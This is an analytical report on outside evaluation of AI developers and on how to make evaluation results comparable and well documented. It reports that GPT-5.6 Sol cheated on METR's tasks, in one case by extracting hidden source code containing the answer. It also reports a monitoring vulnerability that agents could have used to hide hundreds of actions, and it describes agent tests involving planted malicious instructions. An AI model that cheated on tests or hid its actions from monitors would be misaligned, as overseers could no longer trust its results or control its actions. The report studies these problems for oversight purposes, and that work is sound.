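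METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this assessment is less expansive than METR had proposed. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on METR and OpenAI agreeing on its scope.

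Transluce, a non-profit that studies how AI systems behave, will spend six weeks checking the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. Zvi reports that Transluce can't tell the public about results for models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two organisations plan about eight more weeks of work in early 2027, when Transluce would also learn how evaluation results affect release decisions.

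Goodfire will analyze the models' internals to monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Zvi thinks this looks much like contract work, which seems fair. He also relays a report by *The Information* that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire may well make the models safer, but its work should not count as outside scrutiny of OpenAI the way Apollo's does.

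The published accounts give a length for Apollo's and Transluce's work but not for METR's or Goodfire's.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | METR, SecureBio, Accenture's Faculty | Apollo, METR, Transluce, Goodfire |
| Subject | METR: the company's risks, incidents and practices. SecureBio: one chapter of a risk report | A separate assignment for each assessor |
| Length | Amodei promised ongoing access | Apollo: four months. Transluce: six weeks, perhaps eight more in 2027 |
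| Systems and records | METR: roughly what internal risk assessors have | Selected models, checkpoints and records |
| Staff | Employees can talk to METR as to a colleague, except about closed subjects | Apollo and Transluce: approved contacts |
| What stays closed | METR: customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Internal messages; for Apollo, also whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
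| Publication | METR: no veto, narrow redactions it can dispute. SecureBio: only with approval | Apollo: no redactions merely for bad news, but limits on using what staff say. Transluce: nothing on internal-only models |

METR's position at Anthropic is clearly stronger than any assessor's at OpenAI. Among the other assessors, the comparison favours OpenAI, because Apollo has more freedom to publish than SecureBio. OpenAI also has four specialist organisations working at once, which comes closer to meeting the open letter's condition about diverse expertise.

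### Criticism of OpenAI's terms

Critics mostly judge the November agreements against Altman's promise of employee-like access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said the assessors had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the Slack messages in which OpenAI's staff discuss their work. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI selects which staff Apollo can speak to, often approves the individual researchers on the teams, and sets different terms for each organisation.

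OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to talk to employees outside the approved list and can seek an official statement about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving access to the tools and models that mattered most for assessing its key safety claims.

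The absence of standards is a weak defence, because the open letter and the GovAI paper had described in some detail what good access would include two months before OpenAI announced its terms. Even without those documents, "employee-like" has an ordinary meaning, and most employees can message a colleague without asking permission.

The decision on Slack has a better defence. Charnock and colleagues point out that internal messaging mixes safety discussions with personal information and business strategy, so it is difficult to open only part of it. OpenAI could still have offered a compromise, such as letting assessors read its safety teams' channels.

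The restrictions on staff contact seem the most harmful of the limits because of how they combine. Suppose an engineer who is not on the approved list tells an Apollo researcher that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing it substantively with the engineer. It then can't publish what it learned unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, which gives OpenAI some reason to cooperate. But the engineer will know from the start that OpenAI will hear about the conversation, and may say nothing.

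Narrow scope also matters because, as Zvi observes, none of the four assignments covers an embedded evaluator's main job, which is to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An assessor could do excellent work on a single training run without learning whether the company had ignored its own release policy.

Team size is a problem at both companies. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a leading AI company. He said they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents and would miss whatever they didn't reach. The American nuclear regulator stations as few as two resident inspectors at a plant, so a small resident team isn't necessarily unreasonable. But those inspectors check a mature technology against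 detailed rules, while METR has to work out what to look for as it goes. Six people can show that a particular safeguard fails, but they are much less able to show that the company has no serious problems.

### The three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, while OpenAI was still negotiating with assessors, it dismissed the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI and the researchers disagree about the reason for the dismissals.

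Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during that investigation. In posts reproduced by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He said that talking to METR was his job, and he believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that developers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes him denying that he ever shared the company's intellectual property. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to the letter the three published, he had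 removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

OpenAI says it dismissed the three researchers for violating clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, refers to a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers' letter described. OpenAI denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors. It did not say what information the three had mishandled.

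The public evidence is not enough to decide between these accounts. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without exposing the same information again, but a company could also easily use an unspecified breach as a pretext. Balesni and Korbak worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR, but six weeks later it signed a narrow agreement with METR. All three researchers regard the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise.

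Both sides could also be sincere. Without a written rule on what staff may tell an evaluator, a researcher could see a conversation as part of the job while a manager saw it as a leak. Anthropic's rule that staff can treat METR as a colleague, except on a few named subjects, would make such a dispute less likely.

Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may affect what assessors learn. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI employees who remember what happened in October have a strong reason to avoid Apollo's team, even if they have permission to talk to it.

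### Two reports and their redactions

METR has since published findings from inside both companies, and each case shows how publication terms affect what readers can learn.

On 22 October, METR and Redwood described a pilot review of OpenAI's agent monitoring that ran from 21 July to 11 August. Each had sent one researcher, who worked under escort on devices that never left the building. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

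METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had. A reader of the summary therefore can't tell whether anything important is missing. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

METR's other report, on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, came out by the middle of November. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarises it. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It concluded that AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase, and it saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and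 METR said the report omitted some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk.

Readers are better off here than with the OpenAI summary because they know which conclusion to treat with caution, although they still can't check it. An analysis of what is slowing Anthropic's research would probably be useful to its competitors, but a government would also want to read it before deciding how urgently to act. Defining redactions narrowly can't resolve this conflict, because the trade secret and the evidence of danger are in the same paragraph.

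A partial solution is to share the full text privately. The open letter's signatories want evaluators to be able to reach the board directly, and Charnock and colleagues suggest giving a government body a largely unredacted report in particularly serious cases. An institute such as AISI could read the bottleneck analysis and say publicly whether it supports METR's conclusion, without revealing Anthropic's methods. Anthropic would have to agree to this, or a law would have to require it.

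## Why evaluators testing the same model get different results

Even an evaluator with full access and freedom to publish may produce a score that nobody else can use. Two careful teams can give the same model the same questions and report scores several points apart. Scores are comparable when a difference between them reflects the models and not how evaluators tested them. When both teams test the same model, any gap too large to be chance must come from the testing. Having different teams test one model is therefore a good way to check their methods before using them to rank different models.

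Comparability, reproducibility and validity are different properties. A result is reproducible if the same party gets it again by repeating the test, and a test is valid if it measures what it claims to measure. Suppose an institute's scoring software marks any answer containing a comma as wrong, so it rejects "1,200" but accepts "1200". The institute will get the same low score each time, so its result is reproducible, but nobody can fairly compare it with a score from software that accepts commas. If a second institute uses the same faulty software, the two scores will be comparable but invalid.

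### One model, three sets of scores

The network of government institutes has run three joint tests to study these problems. The institutes were examining their own methods, and the models are now old, so the scores don't show what current systems can do.

The first was a pilot in late 2024, described by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), later renamed NAAIMES. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download, on public benchmarks that were probably already too easy for it.

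One benchmark, GSM8K, consists of grade-school maths word problems. All three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean institutes used the same eight examples. The model still scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in Britain's and 96.4% in the American one.

The teams shared their code and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to token limits, which cap the length of an answer, and to output parsing, in which software extracts the final answer from the model's text. A model that runs out of tokens while reasoning never states an answer, and a parser that searches the wrong part of the text can reject a correct one. After the fix, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. Britain's score remained 1.6 points below that of the United States, perhaps partly because Britain used different examples.

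The second benchmark, SQuAD 2.0, tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the passage doesn't answer. The institutes deliberately wrote different prompts for this benchmark to see how much the prompt affected the results.

| Institute | Worked examples | Instructions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | None | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Four | Basic | 77.5 |
| United States | None | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 |

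Nobody had made a mistake, so there was nothing to debug. The American team had simply spent more time improving its prompt.

Even so, better reading may not explain all of the extra 9.4 points over Britain. The score is F1, which combines precision (how much of the model's answer is in the reference answer) with recall (how much of the reference answer the model gives). Suppose the reference answer is "Marie Curie" and the model replies "It was Marie Curie". Two of its four words match, so precision is 0.5, recall is 1, and F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1/(0.5 + 1), or 0.67. An instruction to answer in as few words as possible would raise F1 to 1 without improving the model's understanding of the passage. If the American instructions also led to shorter answers, part of the gap reflects how the model worded them.

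### When equal scores hide a difference

The second joint test, in February 2025, covered ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Kiswahili, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The institutes translated prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, then gave the 6,000 new prompts to two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A language model graded the answers, and people fluent in each language checked its grades.

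The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) found that automated grades were fairly similar across languages, apart from outliers in some categories, such as privacy. But human reviewers found mistakes in the grades for several languages, especially those with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. Without the human check, a reader could have concluded that the models' safeguards worked about equally well in every language. Similar scores are therefore not enough to show that two tests are comparable, because a grader that is less accurate in one language can hide a real difference or create a false one.

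Human reviewers who worked in the same language and had detailed guides still disagreed about what counted as an unsafe answer.

The cybersecurity half of the exercise went more smoothly. The institutes had agreed on prompts beforehand and used one testing framework, Inspect, which saved them much of the time they had spent reconciling results in the pilot.

### Agents in nine languages

The third joint test, in July 2025, covered AI agents, which use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give the full results in *International Joint Testing Exercise*. Half of the test was about fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in English and eight other languages. Two anonymised models each attempted 156 tasks per language. Model A was a larger, closed model, and Model B was a smaller one that anyone can download.

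To pass, an agent had to refuse a malicious request, ignore a malicious instruction planted in a file or web page, or complete a harmless but risky task safely, such as by leaving out a password when posting a file's contents. Human annotators decided whether it passed.

| Language | Model A passed | Model B passed |
|---|---|---|
| English | 57–60% | 24% |
| Japanese | about 52% | about 25% |
| French | 51% | 35% |
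| Kiswahili | 51% | 20% |
| Hindi | 48% | 26% |
| Farsi | 47% | 21% |
| Korean | 40% | 20% |
| Mandarin Chinese | about 39% | about 27% |
| Telugu | about 33% | about 14% |

The Japanese and Mandarin figures combine published rates for different kinds of task, and the Telugu figures are the lowest in the range reported for each model. With 156 tasks and a single run, each of Model A's rates has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so only the larger gaps deserve much attention.

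Different institutes' chapters put Model A's English pass rate at 57.1%, 59.5% and 60%. The institutes may have used slightly different annotations or treated unclear cases differently. Some annotators preferred to mark hard cases as a pass or a fail, while others more often marked them "not applicable".

This matters for the whole table, because each language had its own annotators. A low rate in one language could mean that the model behaved worse in it, that the translation broke some of the tools, or that the annotators were strict. Korea's institute partly avoided the problem by comparing verdicts on matching English and Korean tasks. The agent passed in English and failed in Korean in 50 cases, and did the reverse in only nine. If language made no difference, the 59 cases should have split about evenly. Annotator strictness is a less likely explanation if the same people judged both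 versions, though broken translations could still account for some of the gap.

A high pass rate can also be misleading. Model B resisted more planted instructions in Farsi than in English. Because its tools also failed more often in Farsi, Canada's institute suspected that the model was worse at following the attacker's instructions rather than safer. If so, it would become less safe in Farsi as its Farsi improved. The Korean team recommended reporting refusals separately from success at harmless tasks, which would make such cases easier to spot.

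### How far the model judges agreed with people

Two more models, C and D, judged the same transcripts, and the institutes compared their verdicts with those of the human annotators. On average, Model C disagreed with the annotators about 23% of the time and Model D about 28%. Both were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili for most kinds of task. In Kiswahili, they disagreed with the annotators 38% and 42% of the time. Model D's developer claimed support only for English, so its disagreement with annotators in other languages is not surprising.

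The judges were usually too lenient. In one task, an agent had to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the judges classified the request as harmless. When an agent began a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question, people marked it as a failure, but some judges passed it because the agent hadn't finished.

Even in a joint test with a common guide, the institutes may have calculated disagreement rates differently. For leaks of information in Mandarin, Australia's institute reported disagreement of up to 52% for Model C and 65% for Model D, higher than in any of the three languages that Seah and colleagues list as the worst. The Australian team attributed the high rates partly to cases that people had marked "not applicable". The agreed formula excluded those cases, so the team may have counted them as disagreements while the other institutes left them out.

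### Changing one setting at a time

In the other half of the July 2025 test, the British, Australian and EU teams gave two more models, E and F, cybersecurity tasks from two public benchmarks. They agreed on a baseline and then changed one setting at a time, which is the clearest way to find out what affects the score.

The choice of benchmark mattered most, and most other changes had little effect. Rewording the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools made no significant difference, and doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens helped it solve almost no extra tasks. The token result does not carry over to newer models, since AISI found in summer 2026 that a higher limit did change measured capability.

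Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Model E did worse at high temperatures, while Model F hardly changed, probably because its other settings already limited randomness. The list of lessons at the end swaps the two models, and the official summary, UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, repeats the mistake, so someone who read only the summary would adjust the temperature for the wrong model.

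The teams also found faults in the test environments, such as missing files, in 13–40% of the tasks the models failed. The tasks could still be solved another way, but a model that gave up because of a missing file looked less capable than it was.

### Errors, choices and different questions

These causes call for different responses, so it helps to sort them.

| Cause of the gap | Examples | What to do |
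|---|---|---|
| An error | A parser that rejects correct answers; a missing file; a name translated in the task but not in the tool | Fix it and run the test again |
| A choice | The wording of the prompt; the number of worked examples; the temperature | Report it, ideally with scores under other reasonable choices |
| A different question | Whether a model can ever do a task, or how often it does it | Report both answers and don't treat them as rival estimates |

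Two teams can find out why their results differ by reading each other's transcripts. If one team then wants to withdraw its result, the cause was an error. If both stand by their results and agree that they were trying to measure the same thing, the cause was a difference in how they chose to measure it. Otherwise, they were asking different questions.

Evaluators can report very different results for the same model if one measures its average success rate and another measures how often it succeeds at least once in several attempts. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a task on each attempt, its average success rate is 30%, but its chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. A security team needs the second figure if an attacker can try ten times, while the average is more useful to a company that wants the model to do its accounts. In the July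 2025 test, Model F solved 45 of one benchmark's 79 tasks on some attempts but not on others, so its scores on the two measures would have been very different.

The sorting depends on the evaluators agreeing on the test's purpose. Britain's basic prompt was arguably the best of the three for predicting what a casual user would get, but it would have been close to an error if the three institutes had wanted to know the best Llama could do on SQuAD. Teams that haven't agreed on the purpose will argue about whether a low score is a mistake, and reading transcripts won't settle it.

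### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. On the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the foundation published two scores for the model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. It scored 99.9% with another harness that let it use features OpenAI had designed for managing context, the information a model keeps available as it works.

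Only the harness changed between the two scores, and both are correct because the harnesses measure different things. The standard harness shows how Astra compares with other models under equal conditions, and the foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure. The other shows what Astra can do with tools built for it, which matters more to people who will use it with those tools or are worried about its most dangerous uses.

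The extra 37.2 points came from changing the harness, but nothing in the two scores suggests that a weaker model would have gained as much. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, is therefore half right. To find out whether the gain depends on the model, the foundation could run several companies' models, each with features its own developer designed, and compare how much each improves.

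### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how many hours of skilled human work a task can require before the model's success rate falls to 50%. METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model cheated more than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

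The result depends on how METR scores the cheating:

- about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, which is METR's standard rule
- about 71 hours if METR discards those attempts
- more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success

Evaluators can get different results because they score cheating differently. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, honestly solving three, honestly failing three and cheating on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the cheating attempts are excluded. The effect on the time horizon is much greater because few of METR's tasks are long. Only five of the 228 take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, so the scoring of a few attempts can change the estimate by days.

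This case fits more than one row of the table. The bugs that Sol exploited are errors that METR can fix. METR also had to choose how to score attempts that exploited them, and it reported that choice. The two results also suit different questions, since 11 hours measures what Sol achieves within the rules, while 270 hours measures how long a task it can get marked as solved by any means.

None of the three measures how long a task Sol could complete honestly if it had no chance to cheat. That ability is best treated as missing data. Counting every cheat as a failure assumes that Sol would have failed all those tasks without cheating, and counting every cheat as a success assumes it would have solved them all. Sampling error aside, the true value is probably between the two results. Discarding the cheats works only if Sol cheated as often on tasks it could have solved as on tasks it could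 not. It also left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours.

METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. That was reasonable, but it means the conclusion rests largely on evidence other than METR's own test.

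### Common guidance

Most of the remedies make evaluators' methods more alike. The simplest is written guidance. In January 2026, the American standards agency NIST published a draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and asked for comments until the end of March. The guidance is voluntary and meant for technical staff at developers, deployers and outside evaluators. It covers how to choose a benchmark, run the test and report the results. NAAIMES built on the draft in its own best-practice document that July.

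NAAIMES separates how a model generates its answers from how evaluators score them. Scoring should always be the same for every model in a comparison. The conditions for generating answers should also be the same if the aim is to compare models on one prompt. They may differ if the aim is to measure each model's best performance, since a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly.

This rule is useful for the cases above. The prompts on SQuAD and the harnesses on ARC-AGI-3 changed how models generated answers, so either approach could be right. METR's three values come from scoring, where the rule would require treating cheating the same way for every model. METR already does this, but the problem remains. If one model cheats on 2% of tasks and another on 30%, the common rule hides far more about what the second model can do without cheating than about what the first can.

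The guidance also warns that two evaluators may unknowingly test different versions of a model. Companies that host models sometimes compress them to save money, or limit them to a shorter context window. NAAIMES suggests checking a few results against the developer's published scores and investigating large differences. Evaluators may then look for bugs only until their scores match the developer's. They could guard against this by reading a random sample of transcripts whatever the score, or by preregistering their method, which means writing it down before seeing any results.

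Careful testing takes many attempts, and neither document changes that. Running 156 tasks once takes 156 attempts, whereas trying five prompts with ten attempts each takes 7,800. NAAIMES accepts that outside evaluators often lack the resources to do everything it recommends, but doesn't say what they should do first. It also excludes tests of agents from its document, although it says that many of the practices apply to them. Both of the 2026 cases were tests of agents, so the guidance is least complete for the kind of test on which evaluators' results differ most.

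### Hidden questions held by one body

Another remedy is to have one organisation run the same test on every model. In July 2026, NIST (2026) launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) to do this with data that it keeps secret. Data providers supply a task and a dataset that nobody else can get. Developers submit models, and NIST runs them all, scores them on the same measures, and publishes the scores with their uncertainty.

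Keeping the questions secret prevents developers from training on them. Using a single operator also removes many of the differences that caused problems in the pilot, such as three teams each writing their own parser. Because outside data providers write the tasks, NIST doesn't have to be an expert in every subject.

The disadvantage is that outsiders can't check the questions, so only NIST and the data provider can notice mistakes in an answer key. Participation is also voluntary, so a developer that expects a poor score can decline to take part. And if a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer may be able to see the questions, so keeping them secret could mean asking companies to hand over closely guarded models.

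AITE is still small. It started with three tests and results from one model. NIST plans to expand it in four phases towards hundreds of tests, at a pace that depends on its capacity and how many people take part.

### One script at many sites

Some data can't leave the place that holds it. Hospitals, for example, can rarely share patients' scans. *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a platform that runs tests where the data is held. A committee defines the benchmark and supplies standard software packages for preparing the data and scoring the results, and each model comes in its own package. A hospital downloads the packages, runs them on its own computers and uploads only the scores.

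Organisers of a competition on outlining brain tumours in scans used MedPerf to test 41 models at 32 sites on six continents. Because every site ran the same code, a difference between two hospitals' scores is more likely to come from their patients, scanners or labels. A buyer of medical software would want to know about such differences.

Hospitals that run the same code can still have different data, because each labels its own scans and two radiologists may draw a tumour's edge in different places. Sites also have to approve results before uploading them. This protects patients, but it would also let a hospital withhold an embarrassing score, which would make the average look too good. Early users complained of thin documentation and poor error messages. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026) adds that benchmarks need an administrator's approval, that MedPerf only partly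 reconciles different data formats, and that staff at each site must run the tests themselves. FL-Net is a competing platform, so its developers have a reason to emphasise MedPerf's limits, but these limits are consistent with how Karargyris and colleagues describe the system.

Two government institutes that won't show each other their secret biology questions could still run the same harness and scoring software on them. That would rule out a faulty parser as the cause of a gap between their results, but one set of questions might still be harder than the other.

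### The danger of a shared blind spot

The main objection to this standardisation is that it makes correlated errors more likely. In the 2024 pilot, the institutes found the parsing problem only because their scores differed. If all three had used Singapore's original software and settings, they would probably all have reported about 90% and never looked for the bug.

On the other hand, separate harnesses create more bugs. Suppose each institute that writes its own harness has a 20% chance of making a serious mistake, while a shared harness that many people have checked has a 5% chance. With three separate harnesses, the chance that at least one is faulty is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, so the institutes would have to track down an error in about half their joint tests. But the chance that all three are faulty is only 0.8%, and even then their scores would probably differ. With the shared harness, all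 three institutes would be wrong in 5% of tests, with no disagreement to alert them. On these invented figures, a shared harness is better for routine work, and separate ones are better for results that could justify an irreversible decision.

The objection is weaker against other kinds of standardisation. Agreeing to report settings doesn't make teams' methods more alike, and neither does agreeing on a baseline if each team also runs its own variations, as the institutes did in the cybersecurity tests of July 2025. The objection is strongest against a shared automated grader. NAAIMES wants scoring to be uniform, but the February 2025 test showed that one grader can be wrong in several languages while its results look consistent. NAAIMES therefore also recommends checking automated grades against human ones on a representative sample.

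A similar check on the harness would take little work. Singapore's fix raised its score by 6.3 points, so its first set-up had wrongly failed at least 6.3% of the questions. A second team that ran 50 randomly chosen questions through different software and compared the verdicts one by one would have had about a 96% chance (1 − 0.937⁵⁰) of including at least one of those questions. Comparing only the average scores on 50 questions would have been much less likely to reveal the problem, because a six-point gap in so small a sample could easily be chance.

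## Recording and sharing results so that others can use them

A second team can compare verdicts question by question only if the first team recorded them and is willing to share them. Few published evaluations include that much detail. Many report an average without the settings used to produce it, so anyone who wants to use the result has to guess how the evaluator got it or pay to rerun the test.

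### What a score has to carry

Suppose a university team reports that "Model A solved 40% of our hacking tasks", and a government institute wants to compare this with its own score of 65% for the same model. The table gives a full description of the university's score, with invented details.

| Item | Full description | Why the institute needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The public version of 3 March, with its safeguards on | The institute may have tested a version that doesn't refuse |
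| Test | 50 hacking tasks, second edition | Another edition may be easier |
| Harness | Inspect, with its version number | Different software can give a different score |
| Settings | Temperature 0.7, at most 2 million tokens per task, one attempt | More tokens or attempts may raise the score |
| Elicitation effort | One engineer spent three days improving the prompt on ten other tasks | A low score may reflect a lack of effort |
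| Scoring rule | Share of tasks solved, with cheating counted as failure | The institute may have scored cheating differently |
| Uncertainty | 20 of 50 solved, 95% confidence interval 28–54% | A small gap could be chance |
| Who ran it and who paid | A university team with a foundation grant and free credits from the developer | The team may not want to lose the credits |

From this description, the institute might notice that it allowed ten attempts per task while the university allowed only one, which the 40% figure alone would not show.

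Government institutes already recommend most of these items. The NAAIMES guidance recommends that evaluators record the model, settings, prompts and scoring methods, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that the network's members also agree that a report should describe the elicitation. The Canadian institute's guidance for ISED adds conflicts of interest to the list and recommends confidence intervals in almost every report. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, which gives an interval of 74% to 89%, so a rival that scores 87 may be no better.

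### A shared format for results

Researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found two conflicting scores, 63.7 and 48.8, for Meta's LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* says they needed a lengthy investigation to trace the gap to different harnesses, the software used to run the test. If both reports had named the harness, the researchers would have known where to look.

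Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, use this case to argue for a shared format and a public database of results. Each record is a file that software can read, with up to five parts:

- **Source:** who produced the result, whether they ran the test or copied the score from a paper or leaderboard, and whether they are the model's developer.
- **Model:** which version the evaluator tested and how they reached it, since the same model can give different answers on different companies' servers.
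- **Settings:** the temperature, token limit and similar choices.
- **Results:** the score, its uncertainty and how to read it. For example, 0.31 is a good score for toxicity but a poor one for the share of coding problems solved.
- **Individual answers:** an optional second file with each prompt, the model's output and the verdict.

One record in the EvalEval Coalition's *Every Eval Ever Datastore* gives Grok 2's score on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, as 3.8%. Along with the score, the record includes the model version (grok-2-1212), the harness (version 0.3.87 of Inspect) and the evaluator (Arcadia Impact, listed as a third party).

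The exact score is 0.03846, or 1/26. It could come from one success in 26 tasks, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 19%, or three successes in 78, with an interval of about 1% to 11%. Readers therefore need the number of tasks as well as the score. The format has a field for the number of tasks, but no dedicated field for who paid for a test or how much staff time went into elicitation. Contributors can put such details in a free-text field, but other people's software will probably miss them there.

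Few evaluators would retype old results into a new format, so Batzner and colleagues wrote converters for three common harnesses: Inspect, HELM and lm-eval-harness. The Inspect converter extracts the date, software version and settings from the log of a finished run and standardises the model's name. It then creates an entry for each metric and attaches the standard error to the score. Volunteers have added converters for public leaderboards. A validator checks that each new record has the required fields and correct data types, but it can't verify the score itself.

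Conversion can introduce mistakes. If an lm-eval-harness log has no numeric score for an answer, the converter gives that answer a zero and marks it incorrect. This is a poor choice for a project that otherwise tries to make missing information visible, because it makes a missing score look like a failure by the model.

### What the database holds

By May 2026, the database held about 230,000 results, covering 2,273 benchmarks and 22,235 models. The model count is probably too high, because the list of the 25 most tested models includes both "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", with about 600 results each, as well as "Human".

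About 71% of the results came from alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers. Papers often omit settings, which helps to explain why 99% of results don't identify the service that ran the model. Averaged across the 31 source formats, only 23% of records include the temperature and 30% include the number of samples used to estimate uncertainty.

Batzner and colleagues accept incomplete records in their database because a strict standard would exclude most existing results. That seems right for a historical archive. But contributors have little reason to fill in fields they can leave blank, so a regulator or grant-maker that wants usable results should require more than the database does.

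Nobody can delete or overwrite a record once the project has accepted it. If a contributor finds a mistake, they add a corrected record that points to the old one. If a developer disputes a score because the evaluator used outdated software, the maintainers keep the score, mark it as disputed and invite the developer to submit a new run. These rules stop anyone from quietly removing embarrassing results, but they leave readers, rather than the maintainers, to decide which run is right.

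### Tracing each score to its source

"GPT-5 scored 99.4% on MATH" can refer to any of several tests with similar names. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gives each score a path with up to five levels: the family of benchmarks, the collection in which the score appeared, the benchmark, the subset of questions and the metric. The GPT-5 score belongs to the MATH family and appeared in a collection by the company Artificial Analysis. It measures accuracy on the advanced questions in the MATH-500 benchmark.

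Their software takes results from Every Eval Ever, merges different names for the same model, and adds descriptions of the benchmarks. It then answers four questions about the evidence:

1. Are the basic settings there? These are the temperature and token limit, plus the harness, plan and limits for tests of agents.
2. How many of 28 fields describing the benchmark and its results are filled in?
3. Did the developer or an outsider report the score, and what known risks does the benchmark carry?
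4. If there are several reports of the same score, do they differ by more than 5%, and did the evaluators use different settings?

The software shows researchers the names of the missing fields and gives policymakers a plain sentence, such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." It doesn't assign grades, because Reuel and colleagues want to expose gaps in reporting rather than enforce a standard.

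They applied it to about 102,000 results from 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks:

- 96.5% of the scores lacked at least one basic setting.
- The median benchmark had 10.7% of its documentation, equivalent to three of the 28 fields.
- Only one party had reported a result in 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark.
- Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases.

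The first figure may overstate how much evaluators withhold. If a developer reported the temperature in a PDF and the person who copied the score left it out, the software would count it as missing. For agents, the plan and limits were missing from every result, which suggests that the sources had no matching fields. The figure is better evidence of what a reader can find in the shared record than of what evaluators have disclosed.

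The same caution applies to the comparison between developers and outsiders. For 180 combinations of model and benchmark that both had reported, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings and the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them on average. Outsiders may simply be more likely to upload complete logs, but even their entries omitted most of the settings on average.

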